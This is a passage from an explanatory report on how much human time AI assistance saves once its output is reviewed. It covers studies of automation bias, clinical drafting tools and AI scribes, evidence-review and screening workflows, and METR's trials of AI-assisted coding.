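With the AI, the average error in the experts' estimates fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the experts put an image on the wrong side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for a DNA test that doctors use to choose treatments. On this measure, the AI's advice misled experts slightly more often than it corrected them. In 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side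 in agreement with the AI, while in 29 cases the advice corrected an expert who had been wrong.

There were 19 of these harmful switches with the time limit and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the limit (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that experts relied more on the AI when hurried. On average, they moved 48% of the way from their own first estimate to the AI's without the limit and 54% with it. No group repeated the task without AI, so some experts might have changed their estimates anyway. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that real pathologists are short of time because they have many cases, not because they are working against a countdown.

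Time pressure can also make people rely less on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered alone before seeing the AI's advice. When they had less time to reconsider, they usually relied on the advice less. One possible explanation for both effects is that people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have, whether it is the AI's or their own.

*Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between time pressure and reliance on AI as well established, and uses it to test a new measure of that reliance. Participants have either one hour or four to build web applications with any AI tools they like. This is closer to real work than a 10-second countdown, and a person with four hours could read the code properly.

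Shaw and Nave's preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also found that people follow faulty AI whether or not they are in a hurry. Its three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used reasoning questions and an AI assistant that was secretly set to be right or wrong. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. This pattern persisted under time pressure in the second experiment. Giving reviewers more time may therefore reduce their reliance on bad advice, but it won't necessarily make them check.

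### Trust in the AI

In a 2025 survey of knowledge workers, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues found that those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. This is consistent with trust reducing checking, but the survey asked people to describe their own effort. Someone who checks quickly because they know the subject well may report little critical thinking and still catch the errors. The survey also can't show whether the confidence was misplaced. If the AI was reliable on those tasks, less checking would have been the right choice.

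Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about trust in unchecked output in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. They built CoSLR, a system that helps researchers write systematic reviews (structured summaries of all the studies on a question). The AI drafts search terms, summaries and a report, and the researcher has to approve the work at several checkpoints. After about 15 minutes with the system, 22 of 63 participants (35%) rated their trust in its summaries and reports without further human checking as high. Another 22 were neutral, and 19 rated it as low.

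This suggests that a required approval step will not make everyone check. But the participants were describing their attitudes, and none of them had a real review to finish. Some of the 22 might have read the report carefully if their names had been going on it, and some of the 19 sceptics might have approved it without checking.

Participants who trusted unchecked output more expected to save more time, but the correlation was modest (0.30, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Islam and colleagues take this to mean that both answers partly reflect a general attitude towards AI. The correlation may also arise because people who don't plan to check will finish sooner, like the skimming analyst in Lijo's example. The questionnaire let participants choose only between savings of under 25%, 25 to 50%, and over 50%, so those who thought the system would slow them down couldn't say so. The finding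 that 76% expected to save at least a quarter of their time is therefore poor evidence that the system saves time.

Observed behaviour gives better evidence that trust matters. Shaw and Nave found that participants with higher trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, more experienced pathology experts moved less towards the AI's estimate. Experts also moved further towards it on images where they felt more confident in their final answer, but agreeing with the AI may have caused that confidence. Using AI can raise confidence without good reason. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they consulted it, even after errors. In the Microsoft study of agent traces, people who missed an error were also more confident with the new display.

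Some people may be more inclined to accept what an AI tells them. In both of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people who over-relied on the AI in the first half tended to do so in the second half, and they also worked faster. Their early answers helped to identify them, but personality questionnaires were little help. An employer could therefore use a short test with planted errors to find out who needs more support, instead of asking people how much they trust AI.

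An employer may also be able to change how much people trust a system. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that presenting a detection tool as fallible helped people find cancers. Islam and colleagues suggest stronger checkpoints, such as requiring the user to open a cited source or check a particular claim against the evidence before continuing. They would use these only at the stages where an error does the most damage, because effortful checks at every step would use up the time the system is meant to save.

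### Responsibility

The best-known claim about responsibility comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, the pilot in which three physicians changed little in the AI's drafts but reported saving no time. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox". They argue that physicians who are liable for a report must verify all of it, however accurate the AI is, so a better draft cannot save them much time.

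The pilot did not time any reviews, so it provides only limited evidence that review time "remained comparable" to manual practice, as the paper states. After each case, the physicians rated the time and effort saved on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant the same as writing the report by hand. The average was 4.79, which is not reliably different from 5. The paper's only figure in minutes is a general estimate that a report takes at least 15 minutes to write by hand. A physician could have given a 5 to a review that was two minutes faster or slower than that.

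The average also combines the ratings of three physicians who differed, with individual averages of 5.00, 4.00 and 5.38. The physician who gave the lowest rating for time also gave the AI's drafts the lowest marks overall, and may have disliked the tool. With only three people, one different volunteer could have turned a small loss into a small gain.

Even if the reviews did take as long as writing, liability may not be the reason. The pilot fits the idea that responsibility leads to full checking, but all three physicians were responsible for their reports, so it cannot show what they would have done if someone else had been. They may have needed to study the patient's data anyway to decide on treatment, or been slow because the software was new. Most of the cases were also urgent, which would make a careful doctor read closely whoever was liable.

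Other cases give mixed evidence on whether responsibility makes reviewers check more. The developer who read every line of an agent's code did so because his colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Yet Cigna required its doctors to approve denials, and they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica. Requiring someone's approval may have little effect on how carefully they check if they rarely suffer when the decision is wrong. In Huang and colleagues' model, too, workers check according to what they themselves stand to lose.

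Experiments can test this by making mistakes cost money, though losing a bonus is much less serious than being sued. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for the AI's advice less often when money was at stake, and those who received advice gave more correct answers. Money made no meaningful difference to accuracy among people without AI advice, so it probably worked by making people more careful with the advice. With money at stake, AI advice still made people less willing to admit that they didn't know.

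By contrast, participants with more at stake in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) tended to defer to the AI more when it was wrong, although this was only a trend. Those who took longer to decide stuck to their own correct answers more often, but they also rejected more good advice. Higher stakes may make some people check more and others rely more on the AI, especially if they doubt their own judgement. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback did not stop them from following faulty AI either.

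A fairer test of the accountability paradox would give physicians the same AI drafts and randomly assign who is responsible for the final report. The reviewing physician would sign half the reports, and a colleague would recheck and sign the rest. The researchers would plant a few errors and time every review. If physicians take longer and catch more errors when they sign, responsibility makes review safer but slower. If they take longer but catch no more errors, the extra time is wasted, and the hospital would do better to make the drafts easier to check.

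## Correcting a draft instead of writing one: medicine and other text work

When an AI system drafts a text, the person types less but has to read the draft and correct it. Suppose the person would have written n words unaided, the draft has d words, and correcting it means typing e words. If they write w words a minute and read r words a minute, the draft saves time when

d/r + e/w < n/w, or e < n − d × w/r

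Suppose someone types 52 words a minute and AI drafts a 100-word letter that they would also have written in 100 words. Reading the draft at an ordinary 238 words a minute takes as long as typing 22 words, so the draft saves time if the corrections come to fewer than 78 words. If they check each statement against a patient's record and get through only 60 words a minute, that limit falls to 13 words. If, in addition, their own letter would have been only 60 words long, checking the draft takes longer than typing the letter would have, even if the draft has no errors.

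The formula counts writing time as typing time and leaves out the time people spend working out what to say, which a draft may also shorten. Trials and system logs can capture that time. Most of them come from medicine, where doctors write a lot and the record software logs when they do it.

### Replies to patients' messages

Many hospitals let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some record systems now draft the replies. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied this function for 16 weeks in 2024 at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted a reply from the patient's message and parts of the chart. The clinician saw both the message and the draft, and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page.

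The 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started from the AI's draft in 58% of them. In more than half of those, less than 10% of the final wording matched the draft. So only about a quarter of all replies took 10% or more of their wording from the AI.

| Median per reply | Blank page | Draft, mostly discarded | Draft, at least 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 54 seconds | 53 seconds |
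| Writing or editing | 88 seconds | 100 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 171 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Length of the reply sent | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

Clinicians who kept some of the draft spent 14 seconds less on writing but 19 seconds more on reading. The typical draft they used had 53 words, which takes 13 seconds to read, so the extra reading time is about what they would need to read the draft once and briefly compare it with the patient's question. The 4-second difference in total time could easily be chance. Clinicians who started from a draft but threw most of it away took longest, although some of them may have opened the draft by mistake.

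The clinicians saw each draft before deciding whether to use it, so they could ignore the bad ones. That should have favoured the AI, yet it saved no time. This may be partly because they sent longer replies with the drafts. When clinicians kept text from the shortest drafts, the reply had a median of 35 words, about the same as one written from a blank page, and took 117 seconds instead of 157. Short drafts may have gone with easy questions, so the AI may not account for the full 40-second difference. But longer replies probably used up some of the time the drafts could have saved, and the researchers did not ask patients whether they wanted longer replies.

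Earlier American studies of the same function also found no notable saving, and clinicians there used only about 20% of the drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe one by Tai-Seale and colleagues, in which 52 primary care physicians spent longer reading messages once the drafts appeared, and the time they took to reply did not change significantly. The models in these studies are now old. A better model would need fewer corrections, but a clinician would still have to read the draft, and a 34-word reply takes little typing anyway.

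### Discharge summaries and referrals

Longer documents should offer more room to save effort. Takayama, Sado and colleagues tested this in a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025 (*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 2026). They randomised 21 eye doctors and trainees, and 17 completed the tasks. The other four dropped out for lack of time before they knew their group.

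Each participant produced a discharge summary and then a referral for each of six invented patients, working from the patient's record. Eight participants corrected drafts that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had made by filling in templates from the record. The other nine filled in the same templates themselves. Everyone could copy and paste from the record, and the software timed the work. Specialists scored each document from 0 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

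| | Discharge summary | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 446 seconds | 170 seconds |
| Change in time with an AI draft | −59 seconds | +53 seconds |
| 95% confidence interval | −151 to +32 | −7 to +113 |
| Quality of unedited AI drafts | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Quality without AI | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Quality of edited AI drafts | 7.8 | 8.0 |

The AI draft seems to have made the summary 13% faster and the referral 31% slower, but both intervals include zero. Together, the two documents took about 616 seconds per patient without AI and 610 with it, a saving of 1%. Takayama and colleagues also report an analysis in which both differences are statistically significant, but it treats every document as independent. Each participant wrote six of each kind, so one unusually slow writer can count six times.

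Takayama and colleagues suspect that the referrals took longer with AI because doctors have their own ways of writing them and had to rework text from a rigid template. The order of the tasks may also have mattered, because everyone wrote the referral straight after the summary for the same patient. By then, the doctors without AI knew the case and needed less than three minutes, while those with AI had another draft to read. The order never changed, so the trial cannot separate these explanations.

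The result is more favourable to the AI when quality is considered. Edited drafts scored higher than documents written without AI. The difference was a statistically reliable 1.2 points for referrals and a less certain 0.8 for summaries. The doctors may have spent extra time making the referrals better than adequate. Sending the drafts unedited would have been fastest, but unedited drafts scored lowest.

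These scores need some caution because only one specialist scored each case. The specialists also correctly identified 76% of the summaries and 63% of the referrals written without AI, so they were not fully blind. The hospital's eye department had also helped develop the software. Still, the trial is much better evidence than the three-physician pilot, in which doctors only rated how much time they thought they had saved.

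### Notes drafted from a recorded consultation

An *AI scribe* records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note. It could save more effort than a drafted reply, because a note is longer and the doctor has to write one for nearly every patient. The doctor can also check much of the draft from memory.

The drafts do need checking. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of this technology and related tools. They cite figures showing that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content, and that 44% of these inventions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If these serious errors occurred independently, about one 20-sentence note in eight would contain one. Omissions were more common, affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences, and a reader has to remember the missing content to notice them. In one simulation,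 clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Few other studies measured editing.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), led by Paul Lukac of UCLA Health, was the first randomised trial of the technology. It assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX scribe, Nabla's scribe, or their usual way of writing notes. Physicians reviewed and edited the scribes' drafts during the two-month trial. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the time per note fell among those using Nabla. O'Kane and colleagues describe the trial's changes as modest and note that only one of the two products did better than usual care.

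Both products improved physicians' well-being scores, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, and physicians also found their work less demanding with DAX. A scribe can apparently make the job feel easier without saving much time. However, physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement.

In another randomised trial, clinicians started using an AI scribe at different times, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Clinicians using the scribe spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less on documentation per day, with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

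A much larger study without randomisation found a saving of similar size. In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Compared with the others, adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, or about 3% of those hours. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, so they may have used some of the saved time for other tasks there. Adopters also saw half a patient more per week, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, thought the time savings were too modest to explain why burnout falls when clinicians use scribes.

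Comparing adopters with other clinicians matters because note-writing times can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* gives an example from a group of 3,442 physicians. Scribe users' time in notes fell by 30 seconds per visit, from 5.3 minutes to 4.8, while non-users' time in the same organisation fell by 18 seconds, from 5.0 minutes to 4.7. Subtracting the non-users' improvement leaves a saving of 12 seconds per visit.

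### Emergency departments: what the clock includes

Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied an AI scribe in 14 emergency departments of the American health system Inova. Clinicians chose whether to use it for each note. The researchers could therefore compare notes by the same person with and without the scribe, which means the results can't be explained by quick writers liking the tool more.

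Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without an AI scribe, the median difference in active editing time was 10 seconds, with the AI notes taking longer. The confidence interval ran from a minute less to a minute and a half more, on notes that took 18 to 19 minutes to edit. Revising an AI's draft therefore took about as long as revising one's own. This doesn't show whether the scribe saved time overall, because the editing time for an ordinary note left out the writing or dictating of the first version, which is the work a scribe replaces.

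Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI note. At an average typing speed, that saves two to three minutes of typing, though clinicians who dictate or use templates would save less. Clinicians also finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted and 6 hours earlier for those they sent home. An earlier note helps the next team treat the patient and may spare the doctor an evening of paperwork, but it could take just as long to write. The typical user turned on the AI scribe for only 16% of notes, so clinicians may also have chosen it for patients whose notes they could finish quickly. Kashiouris and colleagues did not check the notes for accuracy.

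*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, another emergency-department study, found that documentation during the shift took 73 seconds less per patient with a scribe, a 28% reduction after adjusting for differences between patients. Over a shift with 20 patients, this would save 24 minutes. The unadjusted averages were 173 seconds with the scribe and 254 without, a small fraction of the editing times at Inova. The two studies evidently measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. The figures also exclude any notes that doctors finish after the shift.

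An AI scribe may greatly reduce documentation time without making the whole visit much shorter. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a primary care simulation in which documentation fell from 36% of the encounter to 11% with a scribe. Including the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing the note, encounters with the scribe were shorter on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

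### An average of 17 studies

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, combined 17 studies in which clinicians reviewed and edited AI drafts. They found a standardised effect on time of −0.72 (95% confidence interval −0.99 to −0.45). Like Hedges' *g* in the Microsoft study of agent traces, this number expresses the difference relative to the typical spread of results. It means that a randomly chosen document written with AI would take less time than one written without it in about 70% of comparisons.

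That looks much better than the trial results, but it doesn't show how many minutes clinicians saved. In the emergency-department study, for example, the unadjusted gap of 81 seconds corresponds to an effect of about −0.5 because documentation times varied widely. If they had varied half as much, the same gap would have given an effect of about −1.

The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain. An estimated 93% of the variation came from real differences between studies (the I² statistic). The average was −0.81 for tools built for clinical notes and −0.32 for general GPT models, with an interval for the latter that just included zero. The only study of replies to patients' messages found −0.02, so a hospital that wants to draft such replies would learn little from the overall average.

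There are also signs that the average is too high. A test for publication bias found that the results were lopsided, as they would be if small studies with disappointing findings had stayed unpublished. Most of the studies were small, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues rate their quality as generally low. None was a randomised controlled trial, and nine compared the same workplace before and after the AI arrived, without a control group, though the eight with a control group gave the same average of −0.72. The randomised trials that followed are a better guide to how much time a scribe saves, and they suggest a modest saving of around 20 minutes a day.

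### Savings calculated from typing speeds

Some studies never time anyone writing without AI. They use the length of the text and a typing speed to calculate how long writing it would have taken.

Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, did this for 248 notes at a hospital in Melbourne. The finished notes contained 54,140 words, which would take 17.4 hours to type at 52 words a minute. For the work with AI, they added up three estimates:

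- 0.7 hours for the AI to generate the notes
- 3.1 hours to read them at 238 words a minute
- 6.5 hours to type the corrections

The total of 10.3 hours gives a saving of 7.1 hours, or 41%. For doctors who type 65 words a minute, the saving is 4.9 hours.

The study counted the words but did not time the doctors. If they read the drafts at half the assumed speed because they were checking them, and would have written notes 20% shorter on their own, the estimated saving over all 248 notes falls from 7.1 hours to about 25 minutes, or 6 seconds per note. The estimate could also be too low, since doctors pause to think when they write and rarely type at full speed. Akhlaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the true figure may be higher or lower. At least one author is affiliated with the company that supplied the scribe, which is another reason to measure the time directly.

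The doctors added text to the AI's drafts 872 times, and in 83% of those cases the information was already in the transcript of the consultation, so most of the additions restored something the AI had left out. Doctors who trusted the draft could have missed these omissions. The estimated saving would then have been even larger, because the estimate treats fewer corrections as less work.

In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Arens, Ngo and colleagues (2025) timed four doctors at an eye clinic in Freiburg as they corrected AI drafts of the closing summary in a patient's letter. This took 54 seconds on average. The researchers estimated the time without AI by dividing the length of the original summary by each doctor's typing speed, which gave 110 seconds. These figures suggest that AI halves the time.

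However, the original summaries averaged 501 characters and the corrected AI versions only 352. Typing 352 characters at the same speed would take 77 seconds, so more than half of the apparent time saving comes from writing less. A shorter summary may be better, and the doctors were supposed to bring each draft up to the standard of the original. But Arens and colleagues point out that the doctors who wrote the originals may have known things about the patient that were not in the rest of the letter. If the shorter versions lack that information, part of the time was saved by leaving it out.

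Both studies show how much people change in a draft, but they can't show how much time the AI saves, because the researchers calculated half of the comparison instead of timing it. In Kyoto, where the software timed both groups, one document took longer to complete with an AI draft, which a calculation from typing speeds would probably not have predicted.

### Evidence reviews

Outside medicine, a British government study followed a much longer piece of writing from start to finish. Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, asked two junior researchers to review the evidence on how new technology affects growth and productivity. Both had the same brief and similar experience, but only one could use AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude. They recorded these hours in early 2024:

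| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

Including revision, the researcher with AI took 23% less time. Before revision, the saving was 36 hours, or 36%. The government departments that commissioned the reviews then judged the AI-assisted draft weaker and somewhat stilted, and revising it took almost nine hours longer than revising the other draft. A comparison that stopped at the first draft would have overstated the time saved by about a third. The saving for the whole organisation could be smaller still, because the table leaves out the hours that senior staff and the departments spent reading and commenting.

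Egan and colleagues judged the final reviews similar in quality, though the two shared only four studies out of about 20 each. Only one person worked on each review, so the difference may be due as much to the researchers as to the AI, and Egan and colleagues call their work a case study. Current tools are also far better than those of early 2024. The pattern across the phases is still informative. The largest saving came in analysis, where the alternative was to read long technical papers, and writing a short reply to a patient involves no such reading for AI to replace.

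### Screening the literature

Larger savings are possible when nobody reviews the AI's output. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared ways of deciding from titles and abstracts which of 1,131 studies to read in full. The lead researcher took 1,176 minutes, or about a minute per study. Four student assistants, who divided the studies between them, took 1,628 minutes in total. With GPT-5.4, a person spent an estimated 12 to 24 minutes uploading files and collecting the results.

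All three kept 82 to 83% of the 316 studies that later proved relevant. On these figures, the AI did the same job as the lead researcher with about 98% less human time. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers estimated the time with AI from memory and left out the time spent writing the instructions. Even with several more hours of human time, the saving would be large.

Rereading every abstract at the lead researcher's pace would take another 1,176 minutes (nearly 20 hours), which would use up most of the time saved. Checking only the 638 studies that GPT-5.4 rejected would take about 11 hours and still save more than 40%. Some checking seems necessary, because when the researchers repeated the run with the same instructions, GPT-5.4 changed its decision on 94 studies, including 29 relevant ones.

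The AI may be more useful as a second screener than for producing a first draft for someone to correct. Reviewers often have two people screen independently and keep any study that either selects. Here, the lead researcher and the student team together found 310 of the 316 relevant studies. The lead researcher and GPT-5.4 found 307 and passed on almost the same number for full reading. Replacing the students with AI would have saved about 1,600 minutes and lost three relevant studies. That is roughly nine hours saved per lost study, which is the break-even defect cost. Losing one study may well matter less than that in a broad survey of a field, but it could matter much more in a medical review where a single trial could change the conclusion.

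The number of lost studies is uncertain, however. Figalová and colleagues confirmed relevance only for studies that the lead researcher, the students, GPT-5.4 or a version of Google's Gemini had kept. Nobody read the full text of the 209 studies that all four rejected, so any relevant ones among them are missing from these figures.

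## Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI wrote any of it, so most software projects already have a routine for checking changes. Programmers can also test much of the code automatically, which isn't possible with a discharge summary. If any AI output can be reviewed with little effort, code is a likely candidate.

### How code review works

A software project keeps its code in a shared *repository*. A developer who wants to fix a bug or add a feature works on a separate copy and then submits a *pull request*, which proposes the changes for the main version and shows every line they would add or remove. Automated checks usually run first. Some check the code against the project's style rules, while others run the software and test whether it behaves as earlier developers specified. Another developer then reads the changes and may ask for revisions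 or reject them. If the changes pass, someone *merges* the pull request, which adds them to the main version.

AI-written code usually gets two rounds of review. The developer who asked for the code checks and repairs it before submitting it, and then a colleague reviews the pull request. A developer who rushes the first round saves time but leaves more for the colleague to find.

Tests spare reviewers the most repetitive part of checking, which is working out by hand whether a change has broken some distant part of the program. But tests catch only what somebody thought to test. If an odd-looking line keeps old files readable and nobody has written a test for old files, an AI can delete the line and every test will still pass. People also have to judge whether the change solves the right problem and whether the next developer will understand it.

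In Lijo's model of checking, good tests have the same effect as a more accurate AI. If 10% of changes contain a defect and tests catch 60% of those before anyone reads the code, the reviewer faces an error rate of 4%. With the values used earlier, the best checking time then falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.8, while the share of changes that go out with a defect stays at 0.85%. The defects that get past the tests are probably harder to find than the others, so the real saving would be smaller.

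### METR's trial of early 2025

In its first trial, METR timed developers from the start of a task until they had dealt with their colleagues' comments. For the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers listed real tasks, or *issues*, from open-source projects they regularly worked on. The issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, took two hours on average. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

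For each of 246 issues, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. These models are long out of date, so the trial is a poor guide to how much time AI saves today. It is still useful for understanding review, because the researchers could see from screen recordings how the developers spent their time.

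Developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which issues would take longest, so they mainly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

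One reason may be that AI made the work feel easier. One developer said that working with it felt like less effort, and another said he "didn't really think about some of the problems". After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Some doctors who used AI scribes also found their work less demanding, though they didn't save much time. If an employer asks programmers whether AI makes them faster, they may answer honestly, based on how hard the work feels, but be wrong about how long it takes.

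### How much of the time went on review

All of the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and three-quarters reported reading every line of it. In recordings of 44 issues where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

Developers took 19% longer with AI and spent 9% of that time reviewing its code, which equals about 11% of the time the work took without AI. If reviewing had taken no time, they would still have been about 8% slower, so reading the AI's code was only part of the problem. The 9% leaves out some of the work of checking and repairing AI code, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately.

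Much of this review yielded no usable code, because developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it without AI. When developers reject a draft, they have already spent time instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output, and they still have to write the code.

There is moderate evidence that AI slowed developers most on the kinds of issue they knew best. They often knew things about the project that nobody had written down. One explained that the developers knew to keep a particular line for compatibility with older versions because they knew what data the code would have to handle, but the AI didn't know this. The AI could be very helpful on unfamiliar work. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) for the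 first time thought the task would have taken three hours longer without it.

Lijo reanalysed the data and found that, after a colleague had reviewed the pull request, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on further fixes if AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes if it wasn't. The 5.2-minute difference could easily be chance, as its confidence interval runs from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more. Becker and colleagues also found the pull requests similar in quality. The trial therefore provides little evidence that developers were passing worse code to their colleagues. But it counted only the developers' own time, so the 19% doesn't include any extra time their colleagues spent reading AI-written code.

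### Why the slowdown can be 19% or 24%

Lijo's figure for average hours is 24%, higher than the typical change of 19%, mainly because times varied more with AI. On a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional differences, the standard deviation was 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without it. If times follow the bell curve on that scale, the average exceeds the typical time by a factor of exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation. The greater spread therefore raises the ratio of average hours by

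exp((0.66² − 0.60²)/2) ≈ 1.04

and 1.19 × 1.04 is about 1.24, in line with the 24% that Lijo finds. In practice, this means that some issues took a very long time with AI and added a lot to the total. A developer could have an ordinary week with AI and then lose a day to one bad issue.

Both figures account for the issues in the AI group being, by chance, slightly harder. Without that adjustment, average time was 34% higher with AI. The evidence that AI slowed developers down at all is also weaker than the headline suggests. Using a method better suited to a trial with only 16 developers, Lijo gets an interval for the 19% slowdown that just includes zero.

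### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

| | First trial | Follow-up: returning developers | Follow-up: new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| 95% confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

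AI seems to have gone from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up, though the new confidence interval includes zero. Lijo compares their average hours and gets a saving of 25%. METR thinks these results probably understate the gain, because developers held back some tasks. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to work without AI.

Leaving out even a few tasks can greatly change the measured saving. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one issue like that and nine others that take two hours each with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the other nine, the trial will show no saving.

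Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had submitted if they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they could use AI.

The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more. The 19% slowdown may therefore apply mainly to small, well-defined tasks in familiar code.

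*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the follow-up and finds speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. When it assumes deliberately high speedups for the missing tasks and developers, the overall speedup rises to 20%. This shows that the missing data could matter more than the data METR collected, though the 20% figure is not a best guess.

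METR (2026) also returned to surveys in May 2026, asking people separately how much AI had increased their speed and how much it had increased the value of their work. The two can differ, since a programmer may use AI to speed up tasks that matter little. METR considers surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions, as the developers' estimates in the first trial showed.

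### Pull requests written by agents

In METR's first trial, developers usually worked alongside the AI, but an agent can also write the whole pull request. Early tests by Becker and colleagues suggested that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the main function of a change right, but typically broke style rules or left out documentation or important tests. Automated checks catch the broken style rules. Missing tests are more serious, because the reviewer then has to read the code to check what a test could have checked in seconds.

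By February 2026, Claude Code wrote roughly 4% of the commits (recorded code changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to METR. GitHub records how long each pull request waited, how many comments it received and whether anyone merged it. These records help track how much attention agents' work gets, but they don't show how well people reviewed it. A pull request merged after two minutes without comment may have been a simple correction, or the reviewer may not have read it.

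A high acceptance rate is ambiguous. If reviewers accepted 90% of an agent's pull requests, up from 70% a year earlier, and wrote half as many comments, the agent might have improved, or the reviewers might have come to trust it too much. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether developers later reversed or repaired the agent's merged code more often than code written by people.

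### OpenAI's count of tasks completed unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's main result, which is that the share of tasks agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October. It rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

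EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

These figures are shares of tasks, so they don't measure human time. A task can count as completed unaided even if a researcher then spends an hour checking the result. OpenAI also estimated the workweeks that went into different areas of research, but described this as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of the time they worked.

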